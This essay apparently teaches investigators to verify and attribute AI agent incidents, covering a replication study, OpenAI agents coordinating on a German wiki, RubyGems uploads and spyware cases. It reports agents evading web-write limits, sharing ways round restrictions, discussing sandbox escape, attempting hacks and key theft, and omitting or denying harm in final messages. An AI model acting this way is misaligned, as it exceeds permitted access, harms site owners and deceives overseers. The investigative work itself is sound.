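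On 14 October 2026 several outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of the Swedish television programme *The Challenge*. The story began in the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary on the news site Omni, unnamed sources told Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit. The agent had then supposedly deleted everything, destroying hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

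Some readers could see from the first day that the claim that an AI agent had deleted an entire season was in doubt. Within ten minutes of Omni's summary, a news-agency story, Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), attributed the same delay to a technical breakdown and did not mention AI in its headline or summary. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) phrased the claim as a question. But Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* led with the agent, and its "reportedly" was easy to overlook.

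*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again for 2027. The trade publication C21Media reported the same denial in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*.

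TV4's version is the better one because a named official stands behind it and the broadcaster was in a position to find out what happened, but TV4 is still an interested party. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the server's log to see which user account deleted the files, and would then have to establish who or what was using that account. The number of articles did not help verify what happened, because they all relied on one newspaper's anonymous sources.

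An agent's own confession is weak evidence that an incident happened. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus that wiped a company's data and then wrote an apology. But a model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it is accurate. Agents also often fail to confess. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found that in 77 of the 136 test sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

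### Replication

Investigators can't rerun an air strike to see whether the same pilot would bomb the same school, but they can come closer to rerunning an AI agent's incident by rebuilding the situation offline and giving a model the same task. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University did this on a large scale in a project called ROGUE-AI.

AI agents first searched the web for public reports in six rounds and collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another AI agent compared each one with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources, including the Swedish television story. This left 244 "verified" incidents,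 meaning that a fuller source supports each record. That source is often one of the parties to the incident, so the standard is weaker than a human-rights investigator's.

Of these, 199 were eligible for replication, because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and a test would not require training a model. The eligible incidents include researchers' demonstrations and developers' own evaluations. Seventy-two caused real harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing what its user had asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

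Two models from different companies labelled each incident's cause, its setting and whether there was an attacker, among other things. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one label differed in 134 incidents, and a third model settled most of those differences. One of the researchers then read 30 random incidents and agreed with the attacker and cause labels in all 30. In a stricter check, a model relabelled the 72 real-harm incidents without seeing the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones for the attacker in 66 incidents but for the cause in only 55, so roughly a quarter of the cause labels depend on the labeller.

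The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each one has two versions that should differ only in the hazard that the report blames. The effect of the hazard on a given model is then:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the replication, a user asks the agent to fix a search function. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. A program checks the database for harm afterwards, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

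Across 108 replications, the five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of the controls. The difference was statistically significant in 32 replications. In another 23, the harm occurred too rarely to be sure of a difference, and two had no usable control. The remaining 51 did not reproduce the harm.

The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 percent of its replications. Current models repeated the reported harm at the first attempt in 57 of 108, or 53 percent. The higher figure includes a second phase, in which the team returned to the 51 failures. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of those cases without changes to the replication, and another 16 worked after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a product detail. The changes had to be consistent with the report and were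 also made to the controls, so the second phase was fair, but retrying failures still raises the success rate.

The replications also have faults. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications, the two versions had the same result on whether the harm repeated in only six cases. In seven of the replications that reproduced the harm, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard.

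### Why a replication can't prove that an incident occurred

A successful replication shows that an agent could have done what the report describes and that the blamed hazard can cause it, but not that an agent was present. Someone could easily recreate the Swedish case by giving an agent access to a server full of video files and an ambiguous request to tidy it up. Even if the agent deleted the season in half of the sessions, TV4's finding of human error would be just as strong. People who invent incidents also tend to choose things that agents plausibly do, so an invented report may replicate very well.

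A replication matters more when people dispute whether the reported behavior was possible. It can refute a company's claim that its agent would never open a restricted page, for example. ROGUE-AI recreated the reported entry of an OpenAI agent into Australian government health portals. The five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 control sessions. This makes the report more credible and supports one explanation of it, but a record of the actual visit would have to come from the portal.

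A failed replication, like a handful of safe answers from a chatbot, is weak evidence. If no harm occurs in 15 sessions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20 percent, and if none occurs in 30, about 11 percent. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce EchoLeak, the well-documented flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, and they say that a failed replication doesn't make a report false.

Missing details often hindered verification. Few reports name the model and its version, and most leave out the conversation before the harmful step. Reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage by deleting and recreating an environment have the same gaps. Amazon disputes this account and blames misconfigured access controls. ROGUE-AI did not reproduce the failure in its cloud version of the incident, but this result supports neither account because the reconstruction relied on guesses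 about what the agent had seen. This is another reason to record the full configuration and conversation at the start.

### AI as an investigator's assistant

ROGUE-AI used AI agents for the searching, checking and labelling, which kept the cost to about $3.28 per replication, including the tests. The agents also made errors, which the team measured. The check for added hints or pressure caught 66 of 80 sentences that the researchers had planted. In another trial, the reviewing model and the automatic checks rejected all eight faulty replications but also 11 of 18 sound ones. A reviewer this strict is much more useful for choosing what a person should recheck than for deciding what to discard.

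WITNESS's staff found more alarming mistakes when they asked chatbots to verify images. They report individual examples, not error rates, and newer models may do better. ChatGPT suggested real border crossings as the location of an entirely AI-generated "CCTV" clip supposedly from Gaza. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, but when the question suggested that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and made up supporting details. The team also edited a picture of a burnt-out shopping centre in Iraq to look intact and gave it a date three months after the fire. Gemini accepted the date because it matched the shadows, and mentioned the fire only when the team asked whether the building still looked like that.

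The Kyiv example is worrying because investigators often have a theory before they ask a chatbot, and its answer may follow the wording of the question. A satellite image is the same whatever the investigator believes. The chatbot's answer can also change from one day to the next, so another investigator may be unable to repeat the check.

It therefore makes sense for models to suggest leads and for people to verify them. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator whom WITNESS cites, recommends treating a language model as an advanced search engine, not as a source of proof. A model can suggest that a church tower resembles one in a particular town, and a person can then confirm or reject the match on a map. Yu and colleagues similarly used models to search for possible fakes and draft the labels, but people checked every label against evidence about that particular image.

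ROGUE-AI's safeguards suit cases with too much material for people to read. A model from another company checks each agent's work, and ordinary code decides the outcome wherever possible. A person decides when no agent can confirm a source or when three labellers give three different answers. Models from different companies can still miss the same things, as the detectors did, so investigators should also read a random sample themselves and publish how often they disagreed with the automated results. They should also keep confidential material out of commercial chatbots, because the provider may store or reuse it.

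## Tracing AI agents to their developer from public records

In the summer of 2026, four researchers asked a language model where AI agents might have left traces on the open web, then checked the places it suggested. They found a nearly abandoned German-language wiki where AI agents had been posting messages to one another. On 4 September the researchers published the messages and named OpenAI as the agents' operator, which OpenAI confirmed the next day. The case is the best test so far of whether outsiders can identify an agent's operator before the developer has said anything.

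### How the researchers searched

Sydney Von Arx runs the Nightingale Collective, a small research group to which Cormac Slade Byrd also belongs. Spencer Kitts worked for the group on contract. The fourth researcher, Thomas Larsen, had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI progress. The four began investigating after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July.

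In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the investigators' description of their search. They asked the model Kimi K3 to list every category of software that might let a visitor who could only read pages leave text behind. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to ask for particular programs in each category, and the answers included the kind of wiki software that the German site appears to run.

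Most human-rights investigations begin with a video or a witness. In this case nobody had complained in public, and the wiki's moderators had simply deleted the posts, so the researchers had to guess what a trace would look like and where to find it. This kind of search can show that something happened but not how common it is, because it only covers the types of site the researchers thought to check.

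### What the agents left behind

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old site that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

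The posts show that each agent had a timed series of questions, usually five, that required looking up data online. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then had to wait more than 43 minutes for the next. The agents were allowed to read the web but not to write to it. They got round that restriction and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways round other restrictions.

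Von Arx and colleagues and Willison give the following dates:

- On 11 May agents first tried to edit a public wiki.
- On 24 May they made their first successful post on DSE Wiki. The early posts were mostly lists of useful links.
- On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam.
- On 16 June activity jumped. Agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week and began to address each other directly.
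- On 19 June an agent posted that someone seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup copy of one.
- On 21 June internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki for the first time.
- On 22 June the posts stopped abruptly, after edits on 26 of the previous 30 days.
- On 26 June 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited. That one day accounts for 30 percent of all the activity that the researchers ascribe to people at OpenAI.
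- On 1 and 2 July agents made a last few edits, on a different topic.

The researchers could still read all this more than two months later because the wiki keeps a history of its edits, including edits to deleted pages. They used that history to rebuild what the moderators had removed. A few pages are lost because the software doesn't save very short edits.

The researchers published their own searchable copy of the posts, with the full data available to download, and invited others to write their own analyses. Willison had turned the data into a public database within hours. Before publishing, the researchers tried to remove all personal information, and they left out every human visitor and editor except moderators deleting the agents' pages.

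Leaving out human traffic protects people who had nothing to do with the incident, but it also removes the evidence for an important finding, the visits from OpenAI-linked addresses. To check those visits, a sceptic would apparently have to use the wiki's own public log, which its owner could delete at any time. If an outside custodian held a second copy of that log, like the one the Yemeni Archive keeps for Bellingcat, that would solve the problem without publishing anyone's address.

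### The grounds for naming OpenAI

The agents' names are the most obvious clue. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, they included "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". But anyone can type a name into a wiki, and another company's model might call itself an OpenAI model because it learned from text that OpenAI's models had written. A customer using an OpenAI model could also run agents under the company's name. A hoax is less likely, because hoaxers usually want an audience and hardly anyone read this wiki. The names are moderate evidence that the agents ran on an OpenAI model, but weaker evidence that OpenAI operated them.

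The posts' network addresses also point weakly to OpenAI. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5 percent of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI often uses. But a huge number of other companies also rent computers from Azure, so the addresses do little more than make it unlikely that the posts came from someone's home connection or from a developer that runs everything in its own data centres. Some of the agents' traffic also came through other cloud companies and through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's location.

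Addresses that belong to a company's fetch tool, a service that retrieves web pages for a model, are more specific. OpenAI publishes the address ranges that ChatGPT's fetch tool uses, so a request from one of them has almost certainly passed through OpenAI's systems. An ordinary ChatGPT user may have asked it to open the page, so the address identifies the developer much better than it identifies the operator.

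The best evidence that OpenAI was running the agents is that OpenAI-linked addresses visited the wiki on 21 June and the agents stopped the next day. If another company had been running them, OpenAI's staff could have read the posts but could hardly have stopped the agents. The visits alone would be much weaker evidence, because people might look at a wiki just because it mentioned their employer so often.

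Even this has other possible explanations. The test may have been due to end on 22 June anyway. The visitors may not have been staff, and the researchers only inferred the link between the addresses and OpenAI. The explanation I find hardest to dismiss is that a customer was running its own tests on an OpenAI model and OpenAI noticed and cut that customer off, which would leave the same sequence in the log.

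Von Arx and colleagues write that the agents "appear to be" internal to OpenAI, and they call their account of events a best guess. They don't give a confidence level for each of their reasons, which would have helped readers see how much the conclusion depends on the events of those two days.

### Names that anyone can copy

Programs that visit websites often give a forged name too. The security company GreyNoise studied automated scanners that identified themselves as AI companies' web crawlers while searching for passwords and access keys. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, the scanners used six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, sending almost equal volumes of traffic under each name from the same 824 addresses. They copied the name of Anthropic's crawler exactly.

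GreyNoise checked all 824 addresses against the ranges that the four companies publish, and none matched. Over the same period, thousands of requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler came from Anthropic's published range, so the check separates the real crawler from the fake. Real crawlers also read the file in which a website states its rules for robots, but the scanners never requested it under any of the six names. One of those names was presented as a Google crawler's, but no Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were forgeries.

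Few websites make any such check. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, reports that the company DataDome tested 698,214 websites by visiting them under the name of an AI assistant, and about 80 percent let it through. Some proposals would have crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, which would be far harder to fake, but few AI companies have adopted them.

Investigators should give a name little weight until an address supports it. A match with a published range is good evidence that the company's systems made the request. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that they didn't, because the published lists cover public products and a developer's internal experiments may well use other addresses. For example, showing that the wiki posts came from ordinary Azure machines would not have ruled out OpenAI as their source.

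Dates also help rule out forgery. Once a company's name is in the news, a prankster has a reason to imitate its agents and a large public dataset to copy from. A post from May 2026, before the news coverage, is much harder to explain as an imitation if a third party recorded it at the time.

### Combining the evidence

Investigators rarely put numbers on a finding, but a small calculation shows how several weak clues can combine into stronger evidence and how they can mislead. The figures here are invented and are not estimates about OpenAI.

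Suppose investigators suspect a company of running some agents. Before they look at the evidence, they put the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. For each piece of evidence, they then estimate how likely it would be if the company had run the agents, and how likely if someone else had. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Chance if the company ran the agents | Chance if someone else did | Likelihood ratio |
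|---|---|---|---|
| The agents use the company's name | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The posts come from a cloud service the company uses | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Company addresses visit, and the posts stop a day later | 30% | 3% | 10 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the investigators multiply the starting odds by each ratio:

1/4 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 15

The odds are now 15 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If the investigators decide that the names could be forged and give them no weight, the first ratio becomes 1. The odds then fall to 5 to 1, or about 83 percent, and the conclusion still holds because most of its support comes from other evidence.

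The attribution is less secure if the investigators were wrong about the visits. If the agents' test was planned to end that week, the likelihood ratio for the visits is only 2. With the names counted again, the odds are then 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. So an investigator with one spare afternoon should spend it checking the evidence about the visits rather than collecting more names.

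Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent both when we assume that the company ran the agents and when we assume that it didn't. Under either assumption, learning about one clue shouldn't change how likely the others are. Clues often aren't independent in this way. Suppose a software package has the company's initials in its title, author field and contact address. If each had a ratio of 3, multiplying them would give 27 and raise the odds from 1 to 4 to almost 7 to 1, or 87 percent. But whoever chose the initials for the title, honestly or not, probably filled in the other fields the same way. If so, the second and third fields add nothing, and the correct odds are 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Investigators who multiplied all three ratios would confidently accuse the company when it more likely didn't run the agents.

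For the same reason, 3,700 names on a wiki shouldn't be counted as 3,700 separate pieces of evidence. Clues of different kinds can also depend on each other. A careful impostor who copied a company's name might also rent machines from its usual cloud provider, and then both the name and the address would lose their value as evidence. In the invented example, only the ratio of 10 would remain, giving odds of 5 to 2, or about 71 percent.

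### What OpenAI disputed and what it confirmed

On 4 September OpenAI told reporters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed. It also disputed that the agents' behaviour amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web. A day later it confirmed the incident and promised to publish a framework for disclosing such events, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Nolan (2026) points out in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story.

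In a Reuters story that Willison quotes, unnamed insiders said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI contested one of these claims, saying it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison rightly calls this denial "quite narrow", since it doesn't address whether officials knew or whether anyone outside the legal team resisted.

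Investigators seldom get an answer this quickly. The confirmation establishes that OpenAI, not the hypothetical customer, ran the agents on the wiki. Some of the researchers' other inferences remain unconfirmed, including that OpenAI probably ended the activity on 22 June.

The confirmation also gave investigators thousands of posts of known origin, which they could compare with other traces.

### The volunteers' search for more sites

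Within hours of the report's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The agent found sites the report had not mentioned. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the volunteer group he belongs to, Swarmchasers, which organises on the chat service Discord. By 10 September its members had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Von Arx and colleagues had meanwhile added ten sites to their report.

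Many of the sites were obscure. Reuters mentions a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. None of their owners replied to its reporters. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics on text-sharing sites. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' queries to an FBI crime-data service, along with somebody's access key. Anyone who republishes such a log has to remove the key first, even though it is already public.

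Axios reports that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, that much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and that the volunteers could not connect most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, OpenAI told Reuters that its review had found nothing else of the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. That statement does not confirm or deny the smaller cases.

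The volunteers' method can count the same evidence twice. A phrase that OpenAI's agents used is a good reason to look at a page, but every page found by searching for that phrase will contain it, so counting it again as evidence of who wrote the page overstates the case. It is better to search with one feature and test with another. For example, volunteers could search for the names and then check whether the posts on each new site also died away around 22 June.

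### The RubyGems packages

On 11 and 12 May 2026 someone uploaded more than 2,000 software packages to RubyGems, the public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Its security team described a major malicious attack and closed the site to new users for four days. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* shows that outsiders understood little about the attack at the time, including what the attackers were trying to steal. Security companies were puzzled that many of the packages collected publicly available documents from British local councils.

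Four months later, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) said they believe the uploads came from internal OpenAI agents doing web-lookup tasks, as on the wiki. They credit Wiedermann-Möller with the discovery. They analyzed the public packages, but also spoke to RubyGems and to a documentation site that the agents had misused.

Kitts and colleagues begin with the code, which an AI-text detector called Pangram rated as entirely machine-written. They say this points to AI agents but not to OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names, fifteen give "oai" as the author, and one has a contact address that begins with "openai". These clues are dependent, like those in the invented example, and together they deserve about as much weight as one of them alone.

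The packages' resemblance to the wiki activity is better evidence, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds it the most convincing. The packages targeted similar kinds of files in similar ways, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The dates also fit, because agents first tried to edit a public wiki on the day the flood of packages began.

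OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public database of software security problems, describes one of the "oai" packages and dates from 7 July, almost two months before the wiki report. So nobody could have invented the package in September to fit the story.

Three of the four people who wrote the wiki report also wrote the RubyGems report, so it is less independent as confirmation than it may look. The agents in the RubyGems case tried to steal users' access keys, but Kitts and colleagues say they don't know whether the attempt worked. They also don't know why the agents chose this approach, because the models' written reasoning is internal to OpenAI.

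### Transluce's reports

Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, looked at a different set of records. The web security service urlquery opens links that people submit and publishes a report on each one. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, which Transluce published on 23 September, found tens of thousands of requests that seemed to come from AI agents trying to get round limits on their web access. In three incidents, agents that had failed to retrieve some data in ordinary ways tried to hack the site that held it:

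- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May
- Data USA, a public statistics site, on 28 May
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June.

Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of these attempts worked, but the service also runs private scans that they couldn't see.

The investigators tie the second and third incidents to the agents from the German wiki by their shared targets, tactics and timing. In the Australian case, the target is quite distinctive. A wiki post of 21 June asks other agents for exact prescription figures for the state of Victoria from the same institute, and it would be odd for two unrelated groups of agents to seek those in the same week. The timing is also good evidence. Thousands of the urlquery requests used one particular method, and that traffic and the wiki posts collapsed on the same day. A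 moderator deleting wiki pages wouldn't have reduced traffic to an unrelated service, which suggests that one operator stopped both.

Shared tactics are the weakest of the three. In October, volunteers writing on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page reported that three other developers' models (MiniMax, GLM and Grok) had tried to get past a US government website's restrictions while taking public tests. If agents from several companies respond to a blocked page in similar ways, the response is weak evidence of whose agent it was.

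Cable and colleagues did not link the New Mexico incident to OpenAI in the same way. They are fairly confident that agents were using the service by 6 March 2026, two months before the wiki posts, and less confident about bursts of simpler requests in November 2025. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues say only that this "likely" overlaps with their findings.

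A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The archive had captured more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".

The requests also matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of test questions from Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Of the requests with the "oai" tag, 99.6 percent combined the codes for that school year, that kind of record and those states. A person or an ordinary scraper would be very unlikely to do that by chance, so the match is strong evidence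 that an AI model was sitting a test. It doesn't indicate whose model it was, because anyone can download the questions. Only the tag points to OpenAI. Someone could have forged it, but they would have had to plant it in a Portuguese archive in June, before there was a story to exploit.

There was less evidence in the Canadian case. In late May and early June, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them were attempts to find or exploit a weakness in the site. The agents behaved much like agents that Cable and colleagues had already attributed to OpenAI. They also used the same archive and looked for similarly obscure facts, over roughly the same period. Cable and colleagues nevertheless write that they "do not confidently attribute" these attempts to the company. I think they were right, because another developer's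 agents could share nearly all of these similarities. Transluce's volunteers were just as cautious in October, when they marked two further cases "Model and operator unknown".

### Forty-eight hours with public data

The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security tested how much a professional team could learn about the reported activity in 48 hours using only public data (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the team counted 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency.

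Majid and colleagues found that agents had reached several unfinished versions of websites that organisations use for testing. Some returned data, though as far as the team knows, all of it was public. The team also found requests for files that could have exposed private settings, but no sign that the requests succeeded.

This was a useful second look at what the agents did, but it is weaker support for the claim that OpenAI ran them. The team set out to study "reported rogue OpenAI agent activity" and drew on the wiki posts, the urlquery reports and the Portuguese archive, which other investigators had already used. Two teams that read the same records may catch each other's mistakes, but they can't supply evidence that the records lack.

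The public record may be missing a good deal, because some of the agents' methods left records that have since been erased or that the public can't open. Majid and colleagues therefore say that public information can't rule out that the agents accessed sensitive data. The organisations that own the websites could check their logs, if they still have them.

### Confidence about who and confidence about why

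Two researchers at Georgetown University rated the evidence for the actor and the cause separately. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, studied 18 incidents from 2026 and grouped them into 16 rows. Each row has one rating for confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and another for confidence in the stated reason. They allow a high rating for the reason only if there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. A selection of their rows:

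| Incident | Confidence in the actor | Confidence in the cause | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | High | Medium, contested | Developer, victim, METR |
| Four incidents in cyber tests (Anthropic) | High | Medium, revised | Developer |
| Probing of three public data sites (two attributed to OpenAI) | High / medium | Medium | Transluce |
| Use of a leaked access key and invented data (OpenAI) | High | Low | Developer |
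| Price collusion between AI agents | High | High | Academic experiments |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Low | Low | Victim |

Lemieux and Abouzeid give a high rating for the actor in 13 of the 16 rows, but for the cause in only one. That row covers price collusion, where researchers ran the experiment themselves and could vary the conditions. The contrast would probably be smaller if outsiders had supplied more of the evidence, because most of the rows rely on a developer's own disclosures, which already identify whose model it was. The actor rating also covers only whether an agent acted, not who was operating it.

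Anthropic's cyber tests show why the two ratings should be separate. In July the company described three incidents in which its models had reached real systems, and blamed them mainly on faults in the test set-up. It gave weight to the models' written reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards a convenient belief. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the causal explanation changed but the attribution never did. The agents' purpose in the Hugging Face intrusion is also still disputed, although METR and Redwood Research could read more than a thousand of OpenAI's transcripts.

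The agents on the German wiki wrote to each other about their work, so outsiders learned more about the cause of the incident than they could have from most server logs. The posts make it fairly clear that the agents were trading answers to beat a time limit. But Von Arx and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. If they were in training, OpenAI's system may have rewarded agents that used the wiki, and so taught later ones to go there.

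Willison suggests this as a possible reason why so many agents chose the same forgotten site. A more ordinary explanation is that separate agents with similar general knowledge might all have started with the same few programs. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, it listed the relevant wiki software near the top. An outsider could test this explanation further by asking OpenAI's public models the same question many times. If they kept giving the same answer, it would show that the agents didn't need special training to find the wiki, but only OpenAI's training records could show whether they had received it.

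## Attributing misuse and military use to people and organisations

OpenAI had both built and run the agents on the German wiki, so naming the company identified both the maker and the user. When people misuse a tool that somebody else made, investigators have more parties to find. If a journalist discovers spyware on her phone, one party made it, usually a company, another used it against her, and somebody above that user may have given the order. Good evidence about one of these parties can be useless for identifying another. When people made sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, the tool and its maker were obvious and many users made their requests in public, whereas spyware customers are more careful to hide their involvement.

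### From an infected phone to a vendor

Citizen Lab's spyware investigations usually start with a victim. *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes the case of a member of Serbia's student protest movement whom Apple had warned of an attack with "mercenary" spyware, the kind that companies sell to governments. Citizen Lab worked with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, and analysed forensic artefacts from the activist's iPhone. Such artefacts can include crash reports, the names of programs that ran and records of data the phone sent. Researchers compare them with traces from infections they have already confirmed.

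The analysis confirmed that an attacker had installed Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The attacker used a "zero-click" exploit in iMessage, which infects a phone without the owner doing anything. Citizen Lab found high-confidence signs of infection from December 2025 to January 2026 and did not rule out other infections. The SHARE Foundation has documented at least 14 such warnings to student protesters and civil-society figures, and an opposition politician also received one. A warning is a good reason to examine a phone, but it doesn't prove that an infection succeeded.

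Phone forensics is not strictly open-source work, because the evidence belongs to the victim. Citizen Lab withheld the activist's name at the activist's request, and also withheld the exact dates of infection. Readers therefore can't repeat the analysis, but a second laboratory could. In 2021 Amnesty International gave Citizen Lab backups of several iPhones without saying whose they were, and Citizen Lab independently found Pegasus in four of them, as Amnesty had.

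The spyware also has to send the data it steals to a server, which gives investigators a second way to trace the vendor. A vendor tends to install the same software for each customer, so the servers often respond to an unusual request in the same unusual way. Once researchers know this pattern, called a fingerprint, they can send the request to millions of internet addresses and list those that match. In *Hide and Seek* (2018), Citizen Lab found 1,091 addresses that matched its fingerprint for Pegasus and sorted some of them into 36 clusters, each apparently a separate customer's system.

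To find the victims' countries, the researchers checked internet providers' DNS servers for recent lookups of the spyware's server names. The results suggested infections in 45 countries. The method is imprecise because a phone that uses a VPN can appear to be in the wrong country. Some customers also spy on people abroad, so the victim's country need not be the customer's.

### From the vendor to the customer

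NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments. If that is true, finding Pegasus on a phone narrows the suspects to a few dozen states. In Serbia, the victims' politics make a domestic agency the obvious suspect, but the infection itself shows only which product the attacker used. Researchers usually infer the customer from the choice of victims, the places where infections occur and the subjects of any bait messages, which zero-click attacks don't use.

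Citizen Lab rates its confidence in this inference separately from its finding about the spyware. In 2022 it reported that spyware had targeted or infected at least 65 people connected with Catalonia. It was confident in identifying the spyware products but did not conclusively attribute the operation to anyone, writing that strong circumstantial evidence suggested a link with the Spanish authorities. Weeks later, Spain's intelligence chief reportedly told a closed parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 Catalan separatists with a judge's approval. That admission supports the inference for some of the victims but does not explain who targeted the others.

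The choice of victims can also change whom investigators suspect. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) traced a hacking group that had targeted hundreds of people and organisations. The researchers first suspected a state, but then noticed that the victims were often on only one side of a lawsuit, business deal or political campaign, which made far more sense for a company that hacks for paying clients.

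Investigations often identify the vendor of a tool but not the customer who used it. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) links messages sent to the journalist Teixeira Cândido to Intellexa's Predator spyware with high confidence. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *‘I literally felt naked’* notes that researchers had already mapped Predator servers in more than a dozen countries, including Angola. Even so, Amnesty wrote that it was "not currently possible to conclusively identify the customer", according to *Intellexa’s Predator spyware used to hack iPhone of journalist in Angola*. Cândido told the Committee to Protect Journalists that he wanted to know who had bought the spyware.

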